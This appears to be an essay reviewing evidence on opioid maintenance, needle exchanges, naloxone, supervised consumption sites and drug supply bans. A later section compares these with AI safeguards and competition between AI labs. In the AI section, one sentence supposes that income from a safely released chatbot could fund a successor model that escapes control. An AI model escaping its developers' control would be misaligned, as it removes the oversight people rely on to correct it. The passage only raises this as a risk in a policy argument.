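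The largest trial was German. Haasen and colleagues (2007), in *Heroin-assisted treatment for opioid dependence*, assigned 515 people to injectable heroin and 500 to oral methadone for a year. Some participants had been injecting heroin while on methadone, and others had not been in treatment. The heroin group did better on both endpoints, which were better physical or mental health and less illicit drug use. *Substitution treatment for opioid addicts in Germany* reports that 67% of the heroin group were still in treatment after a year. However, heroin patients had more serious medical problems than methadone patients, mainly because of injecting, so a clinic needs staff on hand when patients take their dose.

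In 2009, Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues published the main results of Canada's NAOMI trial, which also found that heroin kept more people in treatment than methadone and did more to reduce illicit drug use and crime. *Yet they failed to do so*, an article drawing on participants' experiences, notes that methadone patients also did remarkably well for such a difficult group. Some participants received hydromorphone, another strong opioid, without knowing it, and couldn't tell it from heroin. It seemed to work equally well, though the researchers had not designed the trial to test this. If so, much of the benefit comes from a supervised, injectable opioid and less from heroin in particular.

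A possible explanation for all these results is that the methadone patients were treated poorly. Strang and colleagues (2010), in *Supervised injectable heroin or injectable methadone versus optimised oral methadone*, guarded against this by improving the comparison treatment. They studied patients in England who were still injecting street heroin after at least six months of oral treatment, and assigned them to supervised heroin, supervised injectable methadone or better-run oral methadone. The heroin group cut their use of street heroin much more than the oral methadone group, and more of them stayed in treatment.

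In all five trials, therefore, prescribed heroin helped people for whom methadone had not worked. Participants knew which treatment they were getting, except that the use of hydromorphone in Canada was hidden from them. Those who had volunteered hoping for heroin and got methadone had reason to be disappointed, which could have made them more likely to leave.

### What the trials show together

Mattick and colleagues' eleven trials of methadone had 1,969 participants. The comparison groups received a placebo, a short withdrawal programme, an offer of drug-free treatment, or a place on a waiting list. The table gives the totals, and its last column shows the rate with methadone divided by the rate without it, after weighting the trials. A number below 1 means the outcome was less common with methadone.

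| Outcome | Trials | With methadone | Without methadone | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in treatment (trials since 2000) | 4 | 318 of 433 (73%) | 52 of 317 (16%) | 4.44 (3.26–6.04) |
| Heroin traces in urine or hair | 6 | 281 of 615 (46%) | 342 of 514 (67%) | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) |
| Crime | 3 | 5 of 178 (3%) | 18 of 185 (10%) | 0.39 (0.12–1.25) |
| Deaths | 4 | 3 of 287 (1%) | 8 of 289 (3%) | 0.48 (0.10–2.39) |

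In the trials, methadone clearly improved retention in treatment and reduced heroin use. Crime and deaths were also lower, but the confidence intervals for both risk ratios include 1, so the trials are compatible with methadone making no difference to either. Most of the evidence on crime comes from one trial of 32 men leaving a New York prison in the 1960s.

Such small trials had little chance of settling the question of deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two death rates, p₁ and p₂, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

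n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Mattick and colleagues estimate rates of 1.7% without methadone and 0.8% with it. A trial would need about 2,400 people in each group to detect that difference, or about 4,800 in total, which is more than eight times as many as the four trials had altogether.

So the case that maintenance saves lives depends on observational studies. The review of prisoners describes one that followed 4,357 people after release. The death rate was 0.24 per 100 people per year while they were on methadone, 2.6 among those who never enrolled, and 7.0 among those who dropped out. People who stay in treatment are probably already more stable, which would exaggerate the effect. But the difference is more than tenfold, and other observational studies also find fewer deaths during treatment. It is reasonable to believe that maintenance prevents deaths, although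 the randomised trials have not shown it.

No randomised trial in the review used HIV infection as an endpoint. The evidence that methadone reduces infection is observational too.

Later trials provide more evidence about which drug to use. In one large American trial, 74% of patients on methadone were still in treatment after 24 weeks, compared with 46% of those on buprenorphine, according to *Prior National Drug Abuse Treatment Clinical Trials Network (CTN) opioid use disorder*. An early Cochrane review, *Buprenorphine maintenance versus placebo or methadone maintenance for opioid dependence*, found that only high doses of buprenorphine reduced heroin use more than a placebo. *Relative effectiveness of medications for opioid-related disorders* uses network meta-analysis, a newer method that compares treatments indirectly through the trials that link them. It ranks methadone first for keeping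 people in treatment, buprenorphine second and naltrexone third.

Ordinary clinics may do worse than any of these trials suggest. Mattick and colleagues note that trial patients often got higher doses than patients elsewhere, along with counselling and medical care. Sees and colleagues kept 86% of their maintenance patients for 180 days. The median opioid treatment clinic kept only 27.5% of its patients for that long, according to figures published in January 2026 for 261,025 Americans on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

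### What counts as success

Researchers use retention so often partly because it is easy to measure. *Study protocol of the ESUB-MG cluster randomized trial*, the plan for a French trial of drug testing, explains that retention is the most consistent outcome across trials, whereas researchers rarely report heroin use in a standard way. But retention suits maintenance programmes, which aim to keep their patients, better than withdrawal programmes, which aim to get patients to the point where they no longer need the programme. Patients who leave because they have stopped using heroin count as dropouts, just like those who leave to buy it.

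An older British trial of prescribed heroin shows how much depends on this choice. Patients on heroin were more likely to stay in treatment than patients on oral methadone, but they also kept injecting regularly and taking small amounts of illicit opiates. Heroin did better on retention, but it did not bring those patients closer to giving up opioids.

Retention is still valuable in itself if people really are much more likely to die after dropping out of treatment. It is then a rough substitute for survival, which the trials are too small to measure directly.

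Maintenance also does well when measured by abstinence from illicit drugs, which is closer to what its critics want. aidsmap's *Opiate-substitution therapy quadruples treatment success in Malaysian heroin users* describes a 2008 trial in which people on buprenorphine stayed off illicit drugs about three times as long as people on a placebo. Almost four times as many completed the trial without relapsing. The dispute over endpoints therefore matters less if abstinence means not using street heroin, but it matters as much as before if abstinence means taking no opioid at all.

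How researchers measure an endpoint can matter as much as which endpoint they choose. In an Australian trial, 32% of prisoners on methadone said they had used heroin, compared with 74% of those on the waiting list. Hair tests found heroin in 31% of the methadone group and 37% of the waiting-list group, a difference that could be due to chance. The tests may have missed light use, but the men on the waiting list also wanted methadone, so they had a reason to report that they were still using.

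These studies follow people who are already dependent. They can show that maintenance reduces the harm to each of them, but not whether it changes how many people start using heroin, which also affects total harm.

### Whether governments followed the trials

Hong Kong expanded methadone treatment before its best-known trial was published. Newman (2017), in *Globally Informed, Locally Responsive*, recounts that until the mid-1970s the city offered mainly two abstinence programmes, a compulsory one run by the prisons and a voluntary residential one. The government then decided to offer treatment promptly to everyone dependent on opiates. It opened clinics that admitted people the same day, without an appointment, and did not press them to come off methadone. The government had some local evidence by then. *Research on the Treatment and Rehabilitation of Drug Addicts* describes a three-year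 pilot with 100 former prisoners that finished at the end of 1975. But officials carried out research while expanding the service.

Mainland China waited almost 30 years longer than Hong Kong to adopt methadone maintenance, even though the Hong Kong results were available. Lee and Newman (2017), in *Methadone maintenance*, attribute both decisions to crises, with Hong Kong responding to crime linked to addiction and the mainland to an HIV outbreak.

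Swedish researchers published a randomised trial of methadone in 1981 with 34 people. Seventeen received methadone, and the other 17 were offered drug-free treatment but could not apply for methadone for two years. Four people in the second group died, and none of the methadone patients did. Yet until 2005, Swedish officials remained hostile to methadone and allowed no more than 800 patients into maintenance programmes, according to *Buprenorphine maintenance program with contracted work/education*. That was about a tenth of the country's heroin users around the turn of the century. The trial was very small, but the government could have responded by funding a larger one instead of limiting the treatment.

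Prescribed heroin has a similar history. In Switzerland, existing treatments were not reaching large groups of people. The *Report of the External Panel* (1999), an outside evaluation, explains that health officials chose an observational study mainly to find out whether prescribing heroin was feasible. Switzerland made heroin treatment a regular service on the basis of that study and one randomised trial of 51 people. Later Dutch, German, Canadian and English trials supported the decision much better than the evidence officials had when they made it.

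Australian researchers planned a trial of heroin treatment, but the government stopped it before it began. Around that time, Bammer and colleagues (1999) argued in *The heroin prescribing debate* that policy on heroin treatment had to take account of both science and politics. In Canada, people in the NAOMI trial received heroin or hydromorphone for a year and then had three months to move to conventional treatment. After that the study offered them nothing, even though heroin had worked better for many of them.

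Other governments did respond, some slowly. *'This is hardcore'*, a study of heroin patients in the English town of Middlesbrough, lists Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg among the countries that later made heroin treatment standard practice. Britain recognised it in 2012, two years after its own trial, for the small number of people for whom methadone or residential rehabilitation had repeatedly not worked. That limit fits the evidence, since the trials mostly recruited such people. In 1998, Farrell and Hall had expected heroin to have only a limited role beside the much larger methadone programmes.

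Trial results seem to have mattered most in defining who should get a treatment that a government was already willing to consider. They did much less to persuade unwilling governments to consider one. The evidence on methadone was broadly similar everywhere, but countries facing a visible crisis acted on it sooner.

### The reply from supporters of abstinence

Someone can accept nearly all of these results and still think abstinence is the right goal. Even Bammer and colleagues, who wanted alternatives for people whom methadone didn't help, described the ultimate goal of treatment as overcoming dependence and returning fully to society. The trials show that maintenance works while it lasts. But they rarely follow people for more than a year or two, and dependence can last for decades, so they don't show whether someone is better off after ten years on methadone than after ten years without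 opioids.

Supporters of abstinence can also point out that their approach has never been fairly tested. In the 1981 Swedish study, nobody in the control group took up the drug-free treatment once they learned that they would not get methadone. American researchers planned to randomly assign people to methadone, withdrawal or a therapeutic community (a residential programme in which members help one another stay off drugs), but ethical and practical problems prevented them. Mattick and colleagues acknowledge that people assigned to drug-free programmes tend to drop out, so no proper randomised comparison of methadone with such a programme exists.

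This is a fair objection to the claim that the trials refuted residential abstinence treatment. But the refusals are evidence too, because a treatment that most people with the condition refuse or leave within weeks can't be the main public response to it, even if it works well for those who finish. Everyone in the Stockholm placebo group dropped out, despite intensive therapy. Anyone proposing to make abstinence a condition of help has to count the people who would get no help as a result.

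Supporters of maintenance cite the Dutch patients who deteriorated when their heroin stopped as evidence that treatment should continue for as long as it helps, while supporters of abstinence can cite the same patients as evidence that a year of treatment left people as dependent as before. Both are right about what happened, but they disagree about whether treatment for a long-lasting condition should be expected to end.

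Evidence could narrow that disagreement by showing who can safely stop medication, when, and with what help. American researchers have begun a trial on how long to continue medication and how to end it. Such a trial starts with people who are stable on maintenance, so it could test abstinence much better than the six-day withdrawal in Stockholm did.

A health service can also pursue different goals for different patients. Hong Kong kept both of its abstinence programmes when it opened the methadone clinics, and four decades later it was still running the abstinence programmes almost unchanged.

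## Whether reducing harm encourages the activity

The maintenance trials did not settle whether making drug use safer leads to more of it. Many opponents of harm reduction expect it to because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when the consequences are less severe. For example, someone may watch their luggage less closely if it is insured.

The evidence on whether harm reduction encourages drug use is weaker than the evidence on maintenance, and researchers still dispute it. Studies that measure drug use directly have mostly found no increase after people get clean needles or naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. But a careful American study found more overdose deaths in counties where needle exchanges opened, and nobody has fully explained that result.

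A measure can also create moral hazard and still reduce total harm. If it makes each injection 20% less dangerous, total harm falls as long as the number of injections grows by less than 25%. More generally, the formula for total harm implies that cutting the risk of each use by a share s reduces total harm as long as use grows by less than s/(1 − s).

### Needle exchanges

*High rates of HIV infection among injection drug users* (1997) gave opponents of needle exchange some of their strongest evidence. Julie Bruneau and her colleagues recruited 1,599 people in Montreal who injected drugs. They estimated that people who used the exchanges had a 33% probability of becoming infected with HIV during the study, compared with 13% for people who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for many differences between the two groups.

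Hankins, an epidemiologist at Montreal's public health department, explains in the editorial *Needle exchange* (1997) why the groups were so different. People who came to the exchange were more likely to have paying sexual partners, or to be men who had sex with men. More drug users were also injecting cocaine, which can mean 20 or more injections a day during a binge, compared with two or three for heroin. The exchange's daily limit on needles per person probably hurt cocaine users most.

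The epidemiologist David Vlahov, quoted in POZ's *What's The Point*, adds that the exchange opened for limited hours late at night in the red-light district, while people who stayed away could buy clean needles at pharmacies. So the study largely compared people at high risk with people at lower risk who had another source of needles. Bruneau herself warned against concluding that exchanges cause infections.

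Hankins did take seriously the possibility that a large exchange might introduce people who would otherwise never meet, and that HIV could then spread between their circles. This would count against the exchange even though it isn't moral hazard, since it could happen without anyone becoming less careful.

The later history of Montreal is more encouraging. Bruneau, Daniel and colleagues (2011), in *Trends in human immunodeficiency virus incidence and risk behavior*, followed drug users there from 1992 to 2008. New HIV infections became less common, particularly after 2000, and fewer people shared syringes, even though cocaine and heroin use increased. The study linked always getting syringes from a safe source to a lower risk of HIV only among people who joined after 2004. The city expanded its syringe services over this period, but the study can't show how much they contributed to the fall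 in infections.

The only randomised trial that tested the objection directly, reported in *Needle exchange and injection drug use frequency* (Fisher, Fenaughty and colleagues, 2003), took place in Anchorage, Alaska, between 1997 and 2000. The researchers assigned 600 people who injected drugs to either access to a needle exchange or training in how to buy syringes at pharmacies. The number of injections and the share of urine tests that showed morphine or amphetamine changed in much the same way in both groups.

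This is good evidence against the idea that free needles make people inject more, but it doesn't address the whole objection. Both groups could get clean needles, from an exchange or a pharmacy, so the trial didn't test how a shortage affects injecting. All the participants already injected, so it also couldn't test whether exchanges lead other people to start. The researchers followed up with only 369 of the 600 participants at 12 months.

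Activists had tried to stop the trial before it began. Armstrong and Pustil (1997), in *Out in the Cold*, report that they called it "Tuskegee II", after the American study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, because staff would turn the comparison group away from the exchange. Twenty years later, researchers who reviewed the evidence on hepatitis C said randomised trials in this area were no longer ethical, according to Bristol Health Partners' *Interventions for reducing hepatitis C infection in people who inject drugs*. If they're right, the dispute over needle exchange will have to be settled without randomised trials, which settled much of the dispute over methadone.

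That review, Platt and colleagues' *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission* (2017), found 28 studies but no evidence from randomised trials. Plentiful access to clean needles was associated with a 21% lower risk of hepatitis C, but the confidence interval ran from a 61% reduction to a 61% increase. In the European studies alone, the reduction was 76%. LSHTM's *Global review quantifies impacts of progress in reducing hepatitis C risks* suggests a likely reason for the difference. European studies tended to measure whether people had a clean syringe for every injection, while North American studies often measured how regularly people visited an exchange, even though someone who visits every week can still run out.

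### More overdoses where exchanges opened

*Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) presents the most serious recent evidence against exchanges. Packham, an economist at Vanderbilt University, compared 79 American counties where a total of 86 exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. The estimated effect is the change in the counties with exchanges minus the change in the others. For example, if deaths rose from 10 to 16 per 100,000 people where an exchange opened, and from 10 to 14 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 2 additional deaths per 100,000 people.

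After a syringe exchange opened, HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2%, but opioid deaths rose by 21.6%. By Packham's figures, the typical county had about one fewer HIV diagnosis a year and two or three more opioid deaths. Deaths rose most in rural and poor counties, and after fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, had reached the United States.

If these estimates are right, exchanges did more harm than good in many of those counties. The result on deaths is also more robust than the result on HIV. Packham tried 105 variations of the analysis. All of them showed more deaths, and the increase was statistically significant in 76. The fall in HIV was significant in only 24, even by a looser standard.

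Packham suggests several explanations. Free equipment makes injecting cheaper, users can meet each other and find new suppliers at an exchange, and opening one may signal that the police will be lenient. Only some of these are moral hazard, and the second resembles Hankins's worry about Montreal. Packham had no direct data on how much people injected, so the data on deaths can't show which explanation is correct.

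McKenna objects in *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real-World Drug Environments* that the data omit exchanges that opened and then closed, so the remaining ones may be in the places with the worst problems. This probably matters little, since Packham could find only two closures. McKenna also objects that some exchanges had operated unofficially before their recorded opening.

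McKenna's point about fentanyl is more damaging. Fentanyl reached different places at different times, and health workers who saw it coming may have opened exchanges in response. Deaths would then have risen after the opening regardless of the exchange's effect. Packham shows that deaths were not already rising faster in these counties before the exchanges opened, and some of the analyses compare only counties in the same state and year. Neither check rules out that fentanyl reached a particular county at about the time its exchange opened.

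Other evidence suggests the opposite. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Syringe Distribution Programs May Help Reduce Opioid Overdose Deaths* cites research linking exchanges to fewer hospital admissions for overdose, and attributes this to the naloxone that exchanges hand out. *Reduced injection frequency and increased entry and retention in drug treatment* (2000), a study in Seattle, linked exchange use to less injecting and more methadone treatment, though the people who chose to use an exchange may have been readier to change. By contrast, Packham found that only 1% of clients at an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, accepted a referral to treatment.

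Needle exchanges probably don't make existing users inject much more, at least where they can already buy needles. It is uncertain whether opening an exchange raised overdose deaths during the spread of fentanyl. Around 2013, in the middle of the period Packham studied, only a little over half of American exchanges supplied naloxone. Many more have added it since, so even if Packham's estimate is right, it may not apply to exchanges today.

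### Naloxone

Moral hazard seems most plausible for naloxone, which reduces the chance that an overdose will kill. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) compared American states before and after laws made naloxone easier to get. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, and no overall fall in deaths. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14%. They concluded that each use had become less dangerous but that people used opioids more often, and that the two effects cancelled out.

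Doleac and Mukherjee dropped "moral hazard" from the title of the published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022). They kept the main findings but also said that naloxone has a clear and important role.

More emergency visits are poor evidence of more drug use, because people who give naloxone are supposed to call for help, so someone who would have died at home is now alive in hospital. That person may also overdose again, which raises the number of overdoses even if no one has become more reckless. The health writer Jan Greene reports that critics made the point about hospital visits and added that the government was expanding Medicaid at the same time, which would also send more people to emergency departments. Doleac and Mukherjee redid parts of the analysis and stood by their conclusions.

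In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) could not verify the source of Doleac and Mukherjee's Google search figures, and says that they used the wrong dates for some laws and calculated statistical significance incorrectly. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found that the laws had no effect on emergency admissions for opioids. In Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, Alexeev called the result "a very precise zero".

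That removes most of the support for the original claim about drug use, but it doesn't show that the laws saved lives, because level admissions are as ambiguous as rising ones.

Peet, Powell and Pacula (2024), in *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*, found a simpler reason why the early laws seemed to do so little. Until 2016, pharmacies mostly sold naloxone as an injection, which an untrained bystander would struggle to give. Before then, laws that let pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription led to only 1.41 extra pharmacy claims for naloxone per 100,000 residents. Once Narcan, a nasal spray, came on the market, claims in those states rose by a further 9.20 per 100,000.

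Compared with the 2018 paper's findings, those numbers cast doubt on the moral hazard explanation. Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard* quotes the paper's estimate of 266 extra emergency visits per 100,000 residents every quarter. Pharmacies weren't the only source of naloxone, but it is hard to see how so few extra doses could have changed behaviour on that scale.

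Peet and colleagues found no fall in deaths under the early laws alone, but a significant fall once the spray became available. More people also entered treatment. The main estimate excludes deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids, which had become the largest part of the problem.

*With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) found 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths under the early naloxone laws, so researchers disagree about when these laws began to work. It also found that recreational use of prescription painkillers did not rise.

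Studies that follow individuals have had similar results. A systematic review by Australian researchers found no evidence that take-home naloxone leads to more opioid use, according to AusDoc's *Review debunks take-home naloxone ‘myth’*. Connections' *Injection drug use frequency before and after take-home naloxone training* (2023) describes a later study in which people who inject drugs did not inject more often or spend more of their time using drugs alone after they were trained to use naloxone. Good-quality evidence before that study was limited, so a small effect remains possible.

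### Supervised consumption sites

At a supervised consumption site, people bring their own drugs and use them where staff can respond to an overdose. Vancouver opened North America's first officially approved site in September 2003 (Tyndall, Wood and colleagues, 2006, *HIV seroprevalence among participants at a Supervised Injection Facility in Vancouver, Canada*). Brandon Marshall and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2011 that fatal overdoses within 500 metres of the site fell by 35% after it opened, compared with 9% in the rest of the city.

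A change affecting all of Vancouver would not easily explain such a steep fall so close to the site, but drug users moving away from the area or a change in the local supply could explain part of it. A 2006 study in the *BMJ*, led by Thomas Kerr, addressed moral hazard more directly by following 871 people who injected drugs in the city. After the site opened, the share of former injectors who relapsed rose from 17% to 20%, and the share of current injectors who stopped fell from 17% to 15%. Both results are slightly worse, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

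A 2024 Toronto study in *The Lancet Public Health* found the same pattern with fentanyl in the drug supply. Indhu Rammohan and colleagues reported that overdose deaths fell by about two-thirds in neighbourhoods where sites opened, and did not fall significantly elsewhere. Like Marshall's study, theirs compared places over time. Cities choose where to put such sites, and nobody has run a randomised trial of one.

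### Randomising whole communities

Hankins wrote in 1997 that ethical and practical obstacles ruled out assigning whole cities to have needle exchange or go without. In the HEALing Communities Study, American researchers later did assign whole communities at random, 67 of them in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio, but to a different set of measures. Local groups in 34 communities chose from a menu that included handing out naloxone, expanding treatment with methadone or buprenorphine, and making opioid prescribing safer. The other 33 communities were put on a waiting list.

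The researchers published the main result in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. Between July 2021 and June 2022, opioid overdoses killed 47.2 people per 100,000 in the communities with the programme and 51.7 in those still waiting for it. After adjustment, the rate was 9% lower with the programme, but the confidence interval ran from 24% lower to 9% higher.

Several factors probably explain why the trial found no significant fall in deaths. By the start of the year in which the researchers counted deaths, the communities had begun only 38% of the measures they eventually put in place. The COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the preparations, and fentanyl was making the drug supply more dangerous. Naloxone and treatment were also spreading across the country, including in the waiting communities. The study had aimed for a 40% reduction in deaths, so it was much too small to detect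 a 10% reduction.

The trial therefore shows that even a well-funded effort could not get enough measures such as naloxone and methadone working quickly enough to cut deaths by anything like 40% in that year. It doesn't show that either drug fails to prevent deaths, but health officials can't dismiss the problem of delivery by pointing to trials of individual patients.

A later analysis by the same project found 37% fewer deaths involving both an opioid and a stimulant such as methamphetamine. That may be a real benefit, but it was one of several secondary outcomes, and with several, one is likely to look impressive by chance.

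If handing out naloxone had created moral hazard by making people much more reckless, deaths should have risen in the communities that did it. The upper end of the interval suggests that a rise of much more than 9% is unlikely. But the programme also expanded treatment, which could have hidden a smaller increase in risk-taking, and the main result includes no measure of how much people used drugs.

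### Policy in 2025 and 2026

American policy turned against parts of harm reduction while this evidence was still coming in. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the health department to stop its addiction agency's discretionary grants from funding "harm reduction" or "safe consumption" efforts that, according to the order, only facilitate illegal drug use. The agency's guidance that month still let grant holders use the money for naloxone and fentanyl test strips, but not for syringes or pipes.

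The line fits the evidence poorly. A randomised trial on syringes found no increase in injecting, whereas the best-known claims about moral hazard concerned naloxone. *Needle and syringe programmes to prevent HCV and HIV infection*, from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), rates syringe programmes as "beneficial". McGill University's *Expert* (2026) reports that an international group of researchers called on governments in January 2026 to expand them.

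### Safer models and faster rivals

In the AI dispute, critics worry that a safeguard will lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, and that a careful company in the lead will push other companies to develop models faster. Both would increase AI development and release, which could cancel out a reduction in harm from each model.

Safeguards lead to wider release. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public once it could divert risky requests to a weaker model. Wider release was the purpose of the safeguard, so the release alone is not evidence of moral hazard. The worry is justified if the company overestimates its protection, or if a safeguard against misuse also enables something it doesn't protect against. For example, income from a safely released chatbot can pay for training a successor that might escape control.

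An older example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a step towards aligning AI, and it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, argued in a 2023 essay that the work had sped up AI somewhat but done more good than harm. Others interested in safety disagreed. Neither side could observe what would have happened if nobody had developed the method, or if someone else had developed it a year later.

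Strictly speaking, the effect on rivals is competition rather than moral hazard, because a company that hurries when a competitor is ahead does so out of fear of losing, not because anything feels safer. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the field and calls this "a real tension" in his Race to the Top. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

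Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running both races at once and drawing others into both. He also cites another of Amodei's admissions, that a company in second place can still raise its rivals' standards, though less powerfully. Anthropic could then stay slightly behind, keep some of its good influence and push the field less. How worthwhile that would be depends on how much influence Anthropic lost, which neither of them estimates.

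Invented numbers can again illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that without the careful company, its rivals would build four generations of models over some period, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. With the careful company in the race, the field builds six generations in the same time, but any generation built to the company's standards carries a 1% risk. If all six meet those standards, the total risk falls to 5.9%. If only three do, because rivals speed up without becoming more careful, it rises to 8.7%. If four do, it is about the same as without the company.

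On these figures, joining the race is worthwhile only if the company's practices spread well beyond its own models. Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's standards are too low implies that the 1% should be much closer to 2%. In that case, no amount of imitation by other companies would make up for the extra speed.

There is some evidence that safety practices spread between companies. Amodei says rivals take an interest in a practice once recruits have mentioned it to them. He is hardly a neutral witness, and Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practices they think it likes, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want.

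Rivals' actions are better evidence than their interest. OpenAI brought in outside evaluators in November 2026, a month after Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access. That is what the Race to the Top predicts. But Amodei himself notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for similar steps across the industry, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government.

Evidence of acceleration is no better. More than five groups had copied GPT-2 within six months of its announcement, which suggests that showing what is possible attracts imitators, but some of them might have built such a model anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would need companies' schedules from before a rival's release, to check whether the companies then started their own training runs and launches earlier than planned. Companies keep those schedules secret, though embedded evaluators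 might see them.

Anthropic's decision to put off its next training run from November to January offers a rough test of whether rivals slow down when the leader does. If they race mainly because Anthropic is at the front, some of them should feel able to slow down too. If they keep to their plans, either the leader's speed matters less than Amodei and Mowshowitz both assume, or the rivals have seen a chance to catch up. Launch dates alone couldn't separate those explanations, though the rivals' internal discussions could help. Packham had 79 counties with new syringe exchanges and many more without them, and still couldn't rule out that fentanyl had arrived at the same time. Here there are only a few frontier companies to compare, and none is an independent control because all of them are watching Anthropic.

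## What bans leave behind, for drugs and for AI

A ban must be judged by how much of the activity survives it and how harmful what remains is. Bans on drug supply have usually reduced use at first, but whether the reduction lasted depended mainly on how quickly new suppliers appeared and what else users could switch to. On both counts, governments should find it easier to halt frontier training than to stop drug production, because the largest training runs need thousands of scarce chips. But that advantage shrinks every year as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

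### Supply cuts that lasted and supply cuts that didn't

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. Drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. It stayed there immediately after repeal and took another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

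If 65% of the drinking continued, Prohibition reduced total harm unless each drink became at least 54% more harmful. That is possible, since bootleg spirits were sometimes poisonous and gangs fought over the trade. Miron's later work is also less favourable to the ban. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it, perhaps because bootleggers kept prices low by avoiding taxes and regulations. Dills and Miron estimate that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, by about 10–20%. All these estimates are indirect. Prohibition probably reduced drinking, but by much less in its later years than at first.

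Australia had a more lasting success. In January 2001, heroin suddenly became scarce across the country. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006) reports that opioid deaths among people aged 15 to 54 fell from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001. According to the Beckley Foundation's *The Australian "Heroin Shortage" Six Years On* (2007), these deaths had not risen again.

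Some people injected cocaine or amphetamines instead, and some injected in riskier ways. *Supply control and harm reduction*, a study of New South Wales, warns that the increase in cocaine use may have offset the health benefits. Degenhardt and colleagues found no immediate rise in deaths from other drugs, although they say that health records capture stimulant harms poorly. Still, other harms would have to be very large to cancel out 700 fewer deaths a year.

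Police probably helped cause the shortage. In 2000 they seized more than a tonne of heroin, about 30% of what Australians used in a year, and arrested key people in the few networks that imported most of the country's heroin. But Degenhardt and colleagues doubt that most countries could repeat this. Australia is an isolated island with a fairly small heroin market, and its drug users already had good access to treatment and clean needles, which probably limited the harm from switching drugs.

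The American government disrupted the methamphetamine market in 1995 by targeting the chemicals producers needed. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. But the price was back to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

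Later controls on these chemicals had similar problems. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that limits on cold medicine sales cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but finds no evidence that people used less of the drug. The Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated, introduced similar controls. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* finds no clear fall in arrests or poisonings afterwards, while organised crime became more involved.

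The evidence from China's fentanyl ban is mixed. In May 2019, China banned unlicensed production and export of the whole class of fentanyl drugs. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* reports that seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from over 116 kilograms in 2017 to under 200 grams in 2019. Mexican traffickers then supplied the American market with fentanyl made from Chinese chemicals, and deaths kept rising until 2023.

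Overdose deaths then fell steeply. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a major supply disruption caused much of the decline. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* names restrictions on the chemicals used to make fentanyl as a key factor. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, a reply to the study, points out that overdose deaths peaked in some states as early as 2021, before the proposed shock. It also cites the study's correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, which means that purity statistically accounts for only about 14% of the variation in deaths. The supply shock may well have saved many lives, but it is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

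### Switching to heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases an opioid over twelve hours, but people who crushed the pill got the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush and stopped distributing the old one. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states with high and low rates of OxyContin misuse before the pill was reformulated in 2010. Until then, heroin deaths had followed almost the same path in both groups. Afterwards they rose fastest where misuse had been most common. The researchers estimate that the reformulation may account for up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not change, because the extra heroin deaths roughly cancelled out the deaths that the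 new pill prevented.

Critics object that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why deaths suddenly rose faster that year, or why they rose most in the states where people had misused this particular painkiller.

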